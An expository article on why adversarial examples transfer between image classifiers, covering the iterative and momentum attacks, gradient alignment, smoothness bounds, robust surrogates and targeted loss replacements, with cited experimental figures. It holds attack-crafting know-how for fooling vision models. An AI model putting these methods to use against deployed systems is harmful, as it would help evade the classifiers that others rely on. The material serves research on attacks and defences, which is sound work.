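# Why changing the attack objective can make adversarial examples transfer better: the theoretical arguments and their limits

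## The attack objective and the transfer gap

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Early work found that one altered image often fools several models, even models with different architectures or training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this "the most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples. Researchers now call it transfer, and they treat it as a security problem because an attacker who can neither inspect nor query a model can still build an adversarial example on another model that may fool both. The model the attacker can see is called the surrogate model, S, and the unseen one is the target model, T.

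Adversarial examples that fool one network often fail to fool others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a basic attack on one network. The resulting images fooled that network 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other ordinarily trained networks only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. Many researchers have tried to close this gap by changing what the attacker optimises, such as by using a different loss, penalising some regions of the input space, or averaging over several models. Many of these changes help, and several papers offer proofs of why they should. Judging those proofs requires some notation.

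### The standard problem

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image x (a list of pixel values) and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true label. It is near 0 when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0.

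Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one partial derivative per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

Write L_S(x + δ) for the surrogate's loss on the image x with the perturbation δ added, and L_T(x + δ) for the target's. The standard transfer attack solves

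maximise L_S(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the greatest change to any single pixel value and ε is the budget. A common budget is 16/255, or 16 brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. The formulation has lasted: *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still starts from it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. A targeted attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the chosen label, which is the same as raising its negative, so the problem is still a maximisation.

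The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that fool a target model not used to make them. The white-box success rate is the share that fool the surrogate, the model used to make them. Images that the target misclassifies even without perturbation would inflate the transfer rate, so experimenters usually choose images that the test models classify correctly.

Theorems in this field mostly concern loss, while experiments count misclassifications, and the two are only loosely connected. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees an error, since p_y is then below 1/K and some other class must have a higher probability. A loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, since p_y is then above one half. For ImageNet, the 1,000-class image dataset used in many of these experiments, the two thresholds are about 6.9 and 0.7. Between them, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction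 is correct. Proving that a change raises L_T slightly therefore does not prove that it raises the transfer rate.

### Climbing the surrogate's loss

Nobody can solve the standard problem exactly for a deep network, so attackers climb. Near x the loss is roughly linear:

L_S(x + δ) ≈ L_S(x) + δ · ∇L_S(x)

Each pixel adds its change times its derivative to the predicted rise in loss. Under a max-norm budget, this rise is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative. That gives δ = ε · sign(∇L_S(x)), the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The predicted rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large rise. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives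 the same step as one case of a general result; under a Euclidean budget, the best step points along the gradient itself.

The linear picture gets worse as ε grows. The iterated version therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L_S(x + δ) at the current point.
3. Add α · sign(∇L_S(x + δ)) to δ, where α is a small step size.
4. Clip every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε.
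5. Go back to step 2, T times in all (this T is a number of steps, unrelated to the target).

Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones. If α = ε/T, the clipping has no effect, because T steps of that size cannot exceed the budget. Projected gradient descent is closely related but starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from δ = 0.

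Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory to this procedure. Their attack keeps a running vector g, which starts at zero, and replaces the raw gradient with it:

g ← μ · g + ∇L_S(x + δ) / ‖∇L_S(x + δ)‖₁

δ ← δ + α · sign(g)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient g carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the procedure reduces to the iterated attack, and μ = 1 is a common setting. Dong and colleagues divide each new gradient by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, because they noticed that gradient size varies a lot between steps. Without this division, one step with a large gradient could outweigh the others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, accordingly describes g as accumulating gradient directions rather than raw values.

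Suppose a pixel's normalised derivative over four steps is +0.3, −0.1, +0.3, −0.1, in arbitrary units. The iterated attack without momentum moves the pixel up, down, up, down, so it ends where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the attack follows the sign of the running sum, which is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4. The sum is always positive, so the pixel moves up four times.

In the 2017 experiments, the iterated attack fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, on every image both with and without momentum, but its transfer rate to Inception-v4 was 48.8% with momentum and 22.8% without. White-box success therefore does not show whether a perturbation will transfer.

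### The part the attacker cannot see

What the attacker cares about is L_T, and a trivial identity separates it into a visible and an invisible part:

L_T(x + δ) = L_S(x + δ) + [L_T(x + δ) − L_S(x + δ)]

The attacker controls the surrogate loss and can measure it at every step, but does not see the bracketed term, which depends on the target. That term is usually negative because the attacker tuned δ to S rather than T. The transfer gap is the same term with its sign reversed, L_S(x + δ) − L_T(x + δ). It is how much the loss drops when the example is moved from the surrogate to the target.

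Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, build their theory on this split, but they work with risk, the expected failure of the attack, which the attacker minimises. They average risk over a distribution of possible surrogates and another of possible targets. Target risk then equals surrogate risk plus a transferability gap. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also centres its bound on the difference, which it measures as the greatest discrepancy between target and surrogate losses in a small neighbourhood of the adversarial example. Demontis and colleagues don't use the split and define transferability directly as the target's loss on an example made for the surrogate.

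The equation is an identity, so it always holds, but it doesn't guarantee that raising the surrogate loss will raise the target loss. Suppose a few more attack steps lift the surrogate loss from 8 to 12 while the target loss stays at 2. The attack looks much stronger on the surrogate, but the gap has grown from 6 to 10 and the attack is no stronger on the target. This is roughly what Dong and colleagues mean when they write that the iterated attack can "overfit" the surrogate.

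Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, liken the adversarial example to trained weights, the surrogate to training data and the unseen models to test data. Much of the later theory uses this analogy to borrow from the study of generalisation. This is risky because standard generalisation theorems assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, whereas an attacker's surrogate is hardly a random draw from the same pool as the target.

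A small gap does not by itself show that an attack works. With δ = 0, two accurate and confident models both have a loss near zero, so the gap is near zero even though the attack has not changed the input. A theorem that bounds the gap without constraining the surrogate loss can therefore hold even when the attack fails on both models.

### What an attacker can change

Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families. Four categories are enough for weighing the theoretical arguments: the objective, the optimiser, the surrogate and input transformations.

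Changing the optimiser leaves the objective the same but changes how the attack searches for its maximum. Momentum does this, as does the Nesterov variant of Lin and colleagues, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead, x + δ + α · μ · g, to correct course early. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also changes the optimiser. These attacks maximise the same objective as the iterated attack, so an argument about what makes a good objective cannot explain their gains. The explanation must concern which of many local maxima the search ends in.

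Changing the surrogate can mean picking another network, retraining one, or attacking several at once, which is an ensemble attack. In an ensemble attack, the choice of surrogate overlaps with the choice of objective, because the same networks can be combined in different ways. Dong and colleagues tried averaging the networks' logits, their predicted probabilities or their losses, and each method gives a different function of δ to optimize. Averaging the logits worked best in their tests.

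*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image during the iterations. Transforming the input amounts to attacking a different network, because a network f with a transformation t in front of it is itself a network, f(t(x)). Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation and require that the transformation roughly preserve the loss. They tested brightness scaling on 1,000 images and four networks, and the average loss hardly changed when they multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. Their attack maximises the average loss over five copies of the perturbed image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

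For random transformations the corresponding objective is an expected loss:

maximise E_t[L_S(t(x + δ))] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E_t is the average over random draws of t. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) used an objective of this type for a different purpose, to make a physical object keep fooling one known network from many camera angles. It produced a 3D-printed turtle that the network usually classified as a rifle. The method draws fresh transformations at each step and differentiates through them, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average. An attack that randomly transforms the image before each gradient computation is therefore doing gradient ascent on the expected loss, whether or not its designers describe it that way. This is only approximate when the attack uses the sign of the gradient, because the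 sign of a noisy gradient does not on average equal the sign of the true one. Averaging over several draws or using momentum reduces the mismatch.

Added noise is the special case t(z) = z + ξ, where ξ is a random vector. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats its noise-based attacks as a search for examples that still work under Gaussian noise. It also reports that its adversarial images stopped working after other image transformations much less often than those from ordinary attacks, although Gaussian noise was the only disturbance in the objective.

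### Loss minus a penalty

Many of the modified objectives fit one template:

maximise L_S(x + δ) − λ · P(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

P is a penalty that is large at points the attacker wants to avoid, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. Setting λ = 0 gives the standard problem. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes P to be the largest gradient norm in a small ball around the adversarial example. The expected loss under noise also has this form, with λ = 1 and P equal to the average drop in loss that the noise causes, L_S(x + δ) − E_ξ[L_S(x + δ + ξ)].

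Adding the penalty can lower the surrogate loss, and the identity for L_T shows how large a drop still allows better transfer. Let δ₀ maximise the plain surrogate loss and let δ₁ maximise the penalised one. By definition L_S(x + δ₁) cannot exceed L_S(x + δ₀), so the penalised attack does better on the target only if the transfer gap shrinks by more than the surrogate loss falls. In practice the attacker finds neither maximum, and a penalty may also make the optimisation easier, in which case the surrogate loss could even rise. An experiment that reports only transfer rates cannot separate the effect of a smaller gap from that of a higher surrogate loss.

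The attacker has only S and must be able to compute every part of the objective from it, including P. An argument that a penalty improves transfer must therefore connect a fact about S to a fact about T. To find where it does so, it helps to ask what the argument proves, about which quantity, and under what premise about the target.

Ge and colleagues give a theorem and a corollary, but both concern an efficient way to approximate the gradient of the penalised objective. They state as an assumption that flat points transfer better, then test it by experiment.

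A theoretical result may bound the surrogate loss, the transfer gap, the target loss or the transfer rate, and a bound on one does not automatically carry over to the others. The assumption about the target is often the easiest part of a result to overlook. Zheng and colleagues bound the target risk, but their bound includes a term for how far the target models differ from the surrogates. They do not estimate that term from data, because the attacker has no target models to estimate it with.

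## Gradient alignment between surrogate and target

An attacker chooses the perturbation δ using the surrogate's gradient. When δ is small, its effect on the target's loss depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

Let g = ∇L_S(x) and t = ∇L_T(x) be the two models' loss gradients at the clean image. Here g is the plain surrogate gradient, not the running vector of the momentum attack. The geometry is simplest under a Euclidean budget, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where the attacker takes one step of length ε along g:

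δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

The linear approximation of the target's loss then gives

L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ δ · t = ε · ‖t‖ · cos(g, t)

The last factor, cos(g, t) = g · t / (‖g‖ ‖t‖), is the gradient alignment. It doesn't depend on the length of g, so a steeper loss gives a surrogate no advantage. An attacker who knew t would step along it and gain ε‖t‖. The alignment is therefore the fraction of this white-box gain that the transferred attack achieves.

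An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's gradient is only slightly aligned with the target's. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so a random direction has a mean squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction, and a typical cosine of about 1/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, that is 0.0026. Suppose the target misclassifies an image once its loss has risen by 2, and suppose ε‖t‖ is 20. A random step then typically changes the loss by only about 0.05. A step with an alignment of 0.1 raises it by 2, enough for the target to misclassify the image, even though the two gradients are 84 degrees apart.

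If g and t are the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss, a sign step along g with max-norm budget ε raises the target's loss by about ε · Σ sign(g_i) · t_i. The largest possible rise is about ε · Σ |t_i|. If q is the share of Σ |t_i| that falls on pixel values where g and t have the same sign, the attack achieves a fraction 2q − 1 of the largest possible rise, so it achieves a tenth when q is 55%.

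### A test for any change to the objective

Now let the attacker add a term to the surrogate loss with weight λ, and let r be the gradient of that term at x. For a penalty P that the attacker subtracts, r = −∇P(x). The step now follows g + λr, and the derivative of its alignment with t at λ = 0 is

(‖r‖ / ‖g‖) · [cos(r, t) − cos(g, t) · cos(r, g)]

The factor in front is positive, so adding a little r raises the alignment exactly when

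cos(r, t) > cos(g, t) · cos(r, g)

We can see why by splitting r into a part along g and a part perpendicular to it. The part along g only changes the length of g + λr, and the attacker rescales the step to length ε anyway. The perpendicular part turns the step, which helps if that part has a positive inner product with t. The bracket is this inner product divided by ‖r‖ ‖t‖.

Two cases in the plane show that intuition about gradient alignment can mislead. Both start with g = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), so the alignment is initially 0.6.

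Let r = (−0.5, 1). Moving along r lowers the surrogate's loss, since cos(r, g) = −0.45. The term still passes the test, because cos(r, t) is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.6 × (−0.45) = −0.27. With λ = 0.5, the step direction is (0.75, 0.5) and the alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.94. The surrogate's first-order loss gain falls by 17%, and the target's rises by 57%.

Let r = (1, −0.5) instead. A step along r alone would raise both the surrogate's loss, since cos(r, g) = 0.89, and the target's loss, since cos(r, t) = 0.18. The term still fails the test, because 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.54. With λ = 0.5 the step follows (1.5, −0.25), and its alignment with the target's gradient falls to 0.46.

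The attacker can compute g, r and the cosine between them. The other two cosines depend on t, which the attacker doesn't have, so the attacker can't run the test using the surrogate alone. Suppose the attacker knows nothing about the part of t perpendicular to g, so that each perpendicular direction is as likely as its opposite. The bracket then averages to zero, and no added term helps on average. An argument for a modified objective therefore needs a reason to expect t to lean towards r. There is sometimes a plausible reason, as in an ensemble attack, where r comes from a second surrogate and both surrogates have at least learned the same task as the target. Experimenters, unlike attackers, have the target models and could run the test directly.

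### Three measures of transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived the first-order formula and built three measures from their analysis. The first is the norm of the target's loss gradient, which depends only on the target. The second is the gradient alignment between surrogate and target. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point across retrainings on fresh samples from the same data distribution. This variance does not appear in the formula. It addresses a separate concern, that the attack may find a maximum of the surrogate's loss that would disappear if the surrogate were trained on a different sample.

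They tested the measures on several tasks, one of which was telling handwritten eights from nines in images of 784 pixels. Each target trained on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and they repeated everything ten times. They attacked linear and kernel support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks with two hidden layers. Random forests served only as targets, because a forest has no gradient to follow. Every family came in a strongly regularised and a weakly regularised version. (Regularisation is a training penalty that keeps a model simple.)

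Within each family, the simpler target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. The simpler surrogate produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. The alignment, measured on unmodified test images, correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack, as the formula predicts. A second experiment on Android malware, with about 5,000 malicious and 120,000 legitimate apps, gave mostly the same results.

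These results support the account, but under conditions that favor it. Demontis and colleagues used the negative of the classifier's signed score as the loss. When the classifier is linear, this loss is exactly linear in the input, so the first-order formula is nearly exact. Three of the five classifier families they attacked were linear.

Adversarial examples can transfer to a target that has no gradient, such as a forest. In the digit experiment, examples made on most other models fooled the forests at small budgets. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that decided between eight and nine by checking whether one pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A Euclidean attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere on every path through the tree. In the malware experiment, where the attacker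 could change at most 30 features, the forests were much harder to fool.

Demontis and colleagues concede that a black-box attacker cannot measure alignment. They instead advise using a simple, strongly regularised surrogate, because such surrogates aligned better with the targets on average.

### Bounds from alignment and smoothness

The first-order formula is an approximation with no stated error. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves bounds on the probability of transfer rather than on the loss. Transfer here means that both models classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one.

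The theorems also assume smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance h never changes the loss gradient by more than βh. A smaller β means a smoother model, and β = 0 means the loss is linear in the input. For a β-smooth model, the linear approximation is off by at most βε²/2 when ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The quantities s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels.

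The upper bound rests on a lemma about two directions. Let u and v be unit vectors with u · v ≤ s. Then no δ has a component above ‖δ‖ · √((1 + s)/2) along both of them. The proof takes two lines. The smaller of two numbers is at most their average, and an inner product is at most the product of the lengths, so

min(δ · u, δ · v) ≤ δ · (u + v)/2 ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖u + v‖/2

Since ‖u + v‖² = 2 + 2 u · v ≤ 2 + 2s, the right-hand side is at most ‖δ‖ · √((1 + s)/2). *TRS* instead proves this bound by noting that δ must make an angle with u or with v that is at least half the angle between them. A δ that points halfway between u and v attains the bound when u · v = s.

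For perpendicular gradients the limit is 0.71‖δ‖, and for identical ones it is ‖δ‖. The upper bound follows in four steps.

1. To fool a model, δ must lift the loss of the true label at least as high as the loss of some wrong label.
2. The wrong label's loss starts at ℓ_min or above, where ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives any wrong label on a clean image. It can fall by at most εB + βε²/2, where B is a cap on both models' gradient norms.
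3. By the lemma, at least one model's true-label loss rises by no more than εB · √((1 + s_max)/2) + βε²/2.
4. That model must therefore have had a high loss on the clean image already. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens: a non-negative quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a.

Write ξ_S and ξ_T for the models' average losses on clean images. Adding the two models' probabilities gives

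Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε²]

provided the denominator is positive.

The algebra is correct, but alignment has very little effect on the bound. As s_max goes from 0 to 1, the square root only goes from 0.71 to 1. Ignoring the curvature term, the bound applies to two identical models when εB is below half of ℓ_min, and in that range it also limits every white-box attack. For two models with perpendicular gradients, it applies up to 0.59 of ℓ_min, which extends the range of budgets covered by 17%. In the earlier example, where εB is at least 20, ℓ_min would have to exceed 34 even with perpendicular gradients, so every wrong label on every image would need a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵ or less.

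The lemma is loose because it covers every δ, including one that points halfway between the two gradients. An attacker with only the surrogate cannot find that direction. If the attacker follows g, the first-order formula predicts no increase in the target's loss when the gradients are perpendicular.

The lower bound is meant to do the opposite job and guarantee that transfer happens. For an untargeted attack it reads

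Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_S + η_T) − [ε(1 + α) − c_S(1 − α)] / (ε − c_T) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_T)] · √(2 − 2 s_min)

Here α is the largest allowed probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, and η_S and η_T are the models' error rates on clean images. c_S and c_T measure how far δ must extend along a model's gradient before the model errs, which is the required rise in loss divided by the gradient norm. c_S is the smallest such distance over all images for the surrogate, after subtracting the curvature allowance βε²/2 from the required rise. c_T is the largest for the target, after adding the allowance. The square root is the length of the difference between two unit vectors whose cosine similarity is s_min. It limits how much less far δ can extend along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's.

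*TRS* summarises the right-hand side as C − k√(1 − s_min) with C and k both positive, so that better alignment means a stronger guarantee, but C is not always positive. If the surrogate and target are the same model, then s_min = 1 and the last term disappears. Because c_S is a minimum and c_T a maximum, c_S ≤ c_T. The numerator ε(1 + α) − c_S(1 − α) is then at least (ε − c_T)(1 − α), so the fraction is at least 1 − α and cancels the leading term. What remains is at most −(η_S + η_T). The lower bound on the probability is therefore zero or negative, which makes it vacuous, even though an attack that fools a model always transfers to an identical copy.

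By the same arithmetic, the bound gives no guarantee for any pair with c_S ≤ c_T. A positive guarantee would need the surrogate's easiest image to be harder to attack than the target's hardest one. The bound becomes this weak in the last step of the proof, where Markov's inequality turns a statement about average reach into one about probability.

The theorems do take into account how quickly gradients turn, which alignment at a single image does not measure. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at each training image and still share weaknesses a short distance away if their gradients turn quickly. In one experiment, *TRS* trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and penalised only the similarity of their gradients. A 50-step projected gradient attack with a budget of 0.01 reduced the group's accuracy to 0.0%. When a smoothness penalty was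 added, accuracy under the same attack was 50.5%. However, this is a white-box test of a defence, and the smoothness penalty works by shrinking the gradient norm around the training images. Smaller gradients make any model harder to attack, whether or not attacks transfer less between the networks.

### Lightly robust surrogates

Making a surrogate smoother can reduce its gradient alignment with the target, as adversarial training shows. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples that an attack generates afresh during training. Earlier experiments had found that networks trained against very small perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary networks, while networks trained against large ones do not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*.

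They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds for each setting. They measured alignment as the average cosine over images. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over clean images. As the training budget grew, the surrogates became much smoother at first and then hardly any smoother, while their alignment with ordinary targets declined steadily. This suggests that a little adversarial training makes a surrogate much smoother with a small loss of alignment, while more of it reduces alignment further and adds almost no smoothness.

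Zhang and colleagues followed the lower bound from *TRS* but replaced β with the largest curvature at images from the data distribution. This doesn't fix the bound, since c_S is still a minimum and c_T a maximum. It also introduces a gap in the argument, because limiting curvature at clean images does not limit it between a clean image and its perturbed version. Their measurements don't depend on the theorem, though, and are the more informative part of the paper.

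The table shows some of them for a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target, two common image networks, on CIFAR-10. The attack is projected gradient descent, and the last three columns give the transfer rate (%) at three max-norm budgets.

| How the surrogate was trained | Cosine with target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 50.3 | 82.7 | 95.8 |
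| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 99.7 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and a penalty on the logits' input gradients | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains for weights whose neighbours in weight space also have a low training loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.018 with the target's gradient. Even the ordinary surrogate's gradient has a cosine nearly eight times as large.

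In the third row, a penalty on the input gradient made the network much smoother without changing the alignment, and the transfer rate at 8/255 rose from 71.4% to 93.2%. Alignment at the clean image cannot explain that increase. Smoothness alone does not guarantee better transfer, either. Label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels such as 90% cat instead of 100%, also produced smoother surrogates, but it cut the cosine with the VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.047, and transfer rates fell below those of ordinary training at every budget.

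Zhang and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's gradients align less with the target's when the surrogate learns from a different data distribution than the target. For example, adversarial training changes the images and label smoothing changes the labels. They found the same drop in alignment with mixup and cutmix, which blend pairs of training images and their labels. The explanation fits their results but is still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

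Their results also qualify the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer the simplest surrogate. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation were less smooth than those trained with an input-gradient penalty, yet transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, the surrogates trained with the penalty transferred better in 11 of 12.

### Robust surrogates against robust targets

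Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied adversarially trained surrogates at a larger scale, adversarially training 36 architectures on full ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. From these they chose four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They perturbed 2,000 validation images with a budget of 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input. They then measured each target's accuracy on the perturbed images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

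| Surrogate | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |

The last row averages the clean accuracies that Awad and colleagues report for the same targets, and it is 14 points lower for robust targets than for ordinary ones. Measured from this baseline, attacks from robust surrogates lower accuracy by about the same amount on both, 51 points on robust targets and 52 on ordinary ones. As a share of clean accuracy, robust targets still lose more, about 80% against 66%. The difference between robust and ordinary surrogates is much larger on robust targets, where attacks from ordinary surrogates lower accuracy by only 16 points.

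Adversarial training tends to shrink a network's gradient norm, so the first-order formula suggests that a robust target should be hard to attack, and examples from an ordinary surrogate barely affect it. If examples from a robust surrogate affect it easily, the obvious candidate explanation is that robust networks' gradients are better aligned with each other. Awad and colleagues did not measure alignment, but the CIFAR-10 figures from Zhang and colleagues point that way. The gradient cosine with an adversarially trained VGG16 was 0.131 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 for an adversarially trained one.

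Awad and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to the image features the networks use. They computed which pixels contribute most to a prediction and found that a robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. On this explanation, robust networks would share features, so perturbations that damage those features would transfer. They support this with example images, not a measurement over the whole test set.

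The advantage of robust surrogates shrank or disappeared when an ordinary target came from the same family of networks as the surrogate. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, while the robust version cut it only to 22.9%. Similarly, an ordinary ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, cut the accuracy of the larger ViT-Base to 33.9%, compared with 39.5% for its robust version. Networks of one family probably already have well-aligned gradients, so adversarial training can improve the alignment less and is more likely to harm it. Awad and colleagues used a single training budget, so their study cannot show whether heavier adversarial training would have hurt transfer, as it did on the smaller datasets.

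### Alignment beyond the clean image

One objection is that the formula describes one small step from the clean image, while a typical attack takes ten steps or more. On a 224 by 224 image, a max-norm budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to about 24, and the target's gradient can change direction substantially over that distance.

Smoothness puts a number on how much turning the account survives. For a β-smooth target,

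L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≥ ε · ‖t‖ · cos(g, t) − βε²/2

In the running example, the first term is 2, so the inequality guarantees a rise only if βε² is below 4. That condition limits the change in the target's gradient over the whole step to less than 4/ε, which is a fifth of the gradient's length of 20/ε. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit.

The formula itself can be repaired by applying it one step at a time. If an attack takes many short steps of length a, the target's loss rises by about

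Σ_k a · ‖t_k‖ · cos(g_k, t_k)

where g_k and t_k are the two gradients at the k-th point on the path. This holds for any total budget as long as the steps are short. The test for a modified objective carries over too, with the gradients at each point in place of those at x. The part that fails to carry over is the use of a single cosine, measured at the clean image, to summarise the whole path. The surrogate chose that path, and the attack may well wander into regions where the surrogate's loss is high for reasons the target doesn't share.

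The CIFAR-10 data from Zhang and colleagues support this. They correlated each surrogate's properties with its transfer rate, for four targets and three budgets. Between budgets of 4/255 and 16/255, the correlation with alignment fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.59–0.82, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. Part of the drop for alignment may occur because success rates cluster near 100% at the largest budget. On ImageNette the shift was weaker, and for two of the four targets alignment predicted transfer almost equally well at all three budgets.

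Adversarial examples from the CIFAR-10 surrogate trained with an input-gradient penalty transferred to DenseNet121 less often than those from the ordinary surrogate at a perturbation limit of 4/255 (63.7% against 70.7%), but more often at 8/255 (96.9% against 93.0%). Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient alignment at the clean image matters most when the perturbation must be small, and that a smooth surrogate keeps this alignment farther from that image.

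Some observations contradict the first-order account. A cosine never exceeds 1, so by the formula a transfer attack can at best equal a white-box attack with the same budget. Demontis and colleagues found transfer attacks that did better in their experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input, and they cite earlier work that reported the same for adversarial examples. They argue that a white-box attacker climbs the target's own loss, which may be rough and full of poor local maxima, while a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better maximum.

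## Replacing the cross-entropy loss

In a targeted attack the usual objective is the negative cross-entropy, log p_t, where p_t is the probability that the surrogate gives to the wanted class t. (In this section t marks a class, not the target model's gradient.) The gradient of this objective shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. Since 2020 several groups have replaced the objective and reached much higher transfer rates. The shrinking gradient may not be the reason, because most attacks discard the size of the gradient.

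### The gradient of a targeted attack

Softmax gives log p_t = z_t − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇log p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

The sum runs over all classes, including t. Taking the wanted class out of it leaves

∇log p_t = (1 − p_t) · [∇z_t − Σ_{i≠t} q_i ∇z_i], with q_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

The weights q_i sum to 1, so the bracket compares the target logit with a weighted mean of the other logits. Each q_i is the probability the surrogate would assign to class i if the target class were left out of the softmax, so the highest of the other logits gets the most weight.

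The factor in front, 1 − p_t, falls from 0.5 at p_t = 0.5 to 0.01 at p_t = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p_t = 0.9999. With only two classes, the target logit leads by 0, 4.6 and 9.2 at these probabilities, so even a modest lead makes the gradient almost disappear.

In an untargeted attack, the corresponding factor is 1 − p_y, where y is the true label. It starts near 0 on a confidently classified image and rises towards 1 as the attack succeeds, so the literature treats vanishing gradients mainly as a problem for targeted attacks.

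### Losses that do not saturate

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, proposed a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)])

Here u is the logit vector divided by the sum of its absolute values. The vector v has a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, minus a small constant that keeps it just inside the unit ball. Distances grow without limit towards the ball's surface, so the gradient grows as u approaches v. The method also adds a triplet loss, which pushes the output towards the target class and away from the true label. In the 2020 tests, each attack ran for 20 steps on five networks at once, and transfer was measured on a sixth. The average targeted transfer rate was 29.1% for a cross-entropy attack with randomly resized inputs, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance, and 38.0%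 with the Poincaré distance and triplet loss together.

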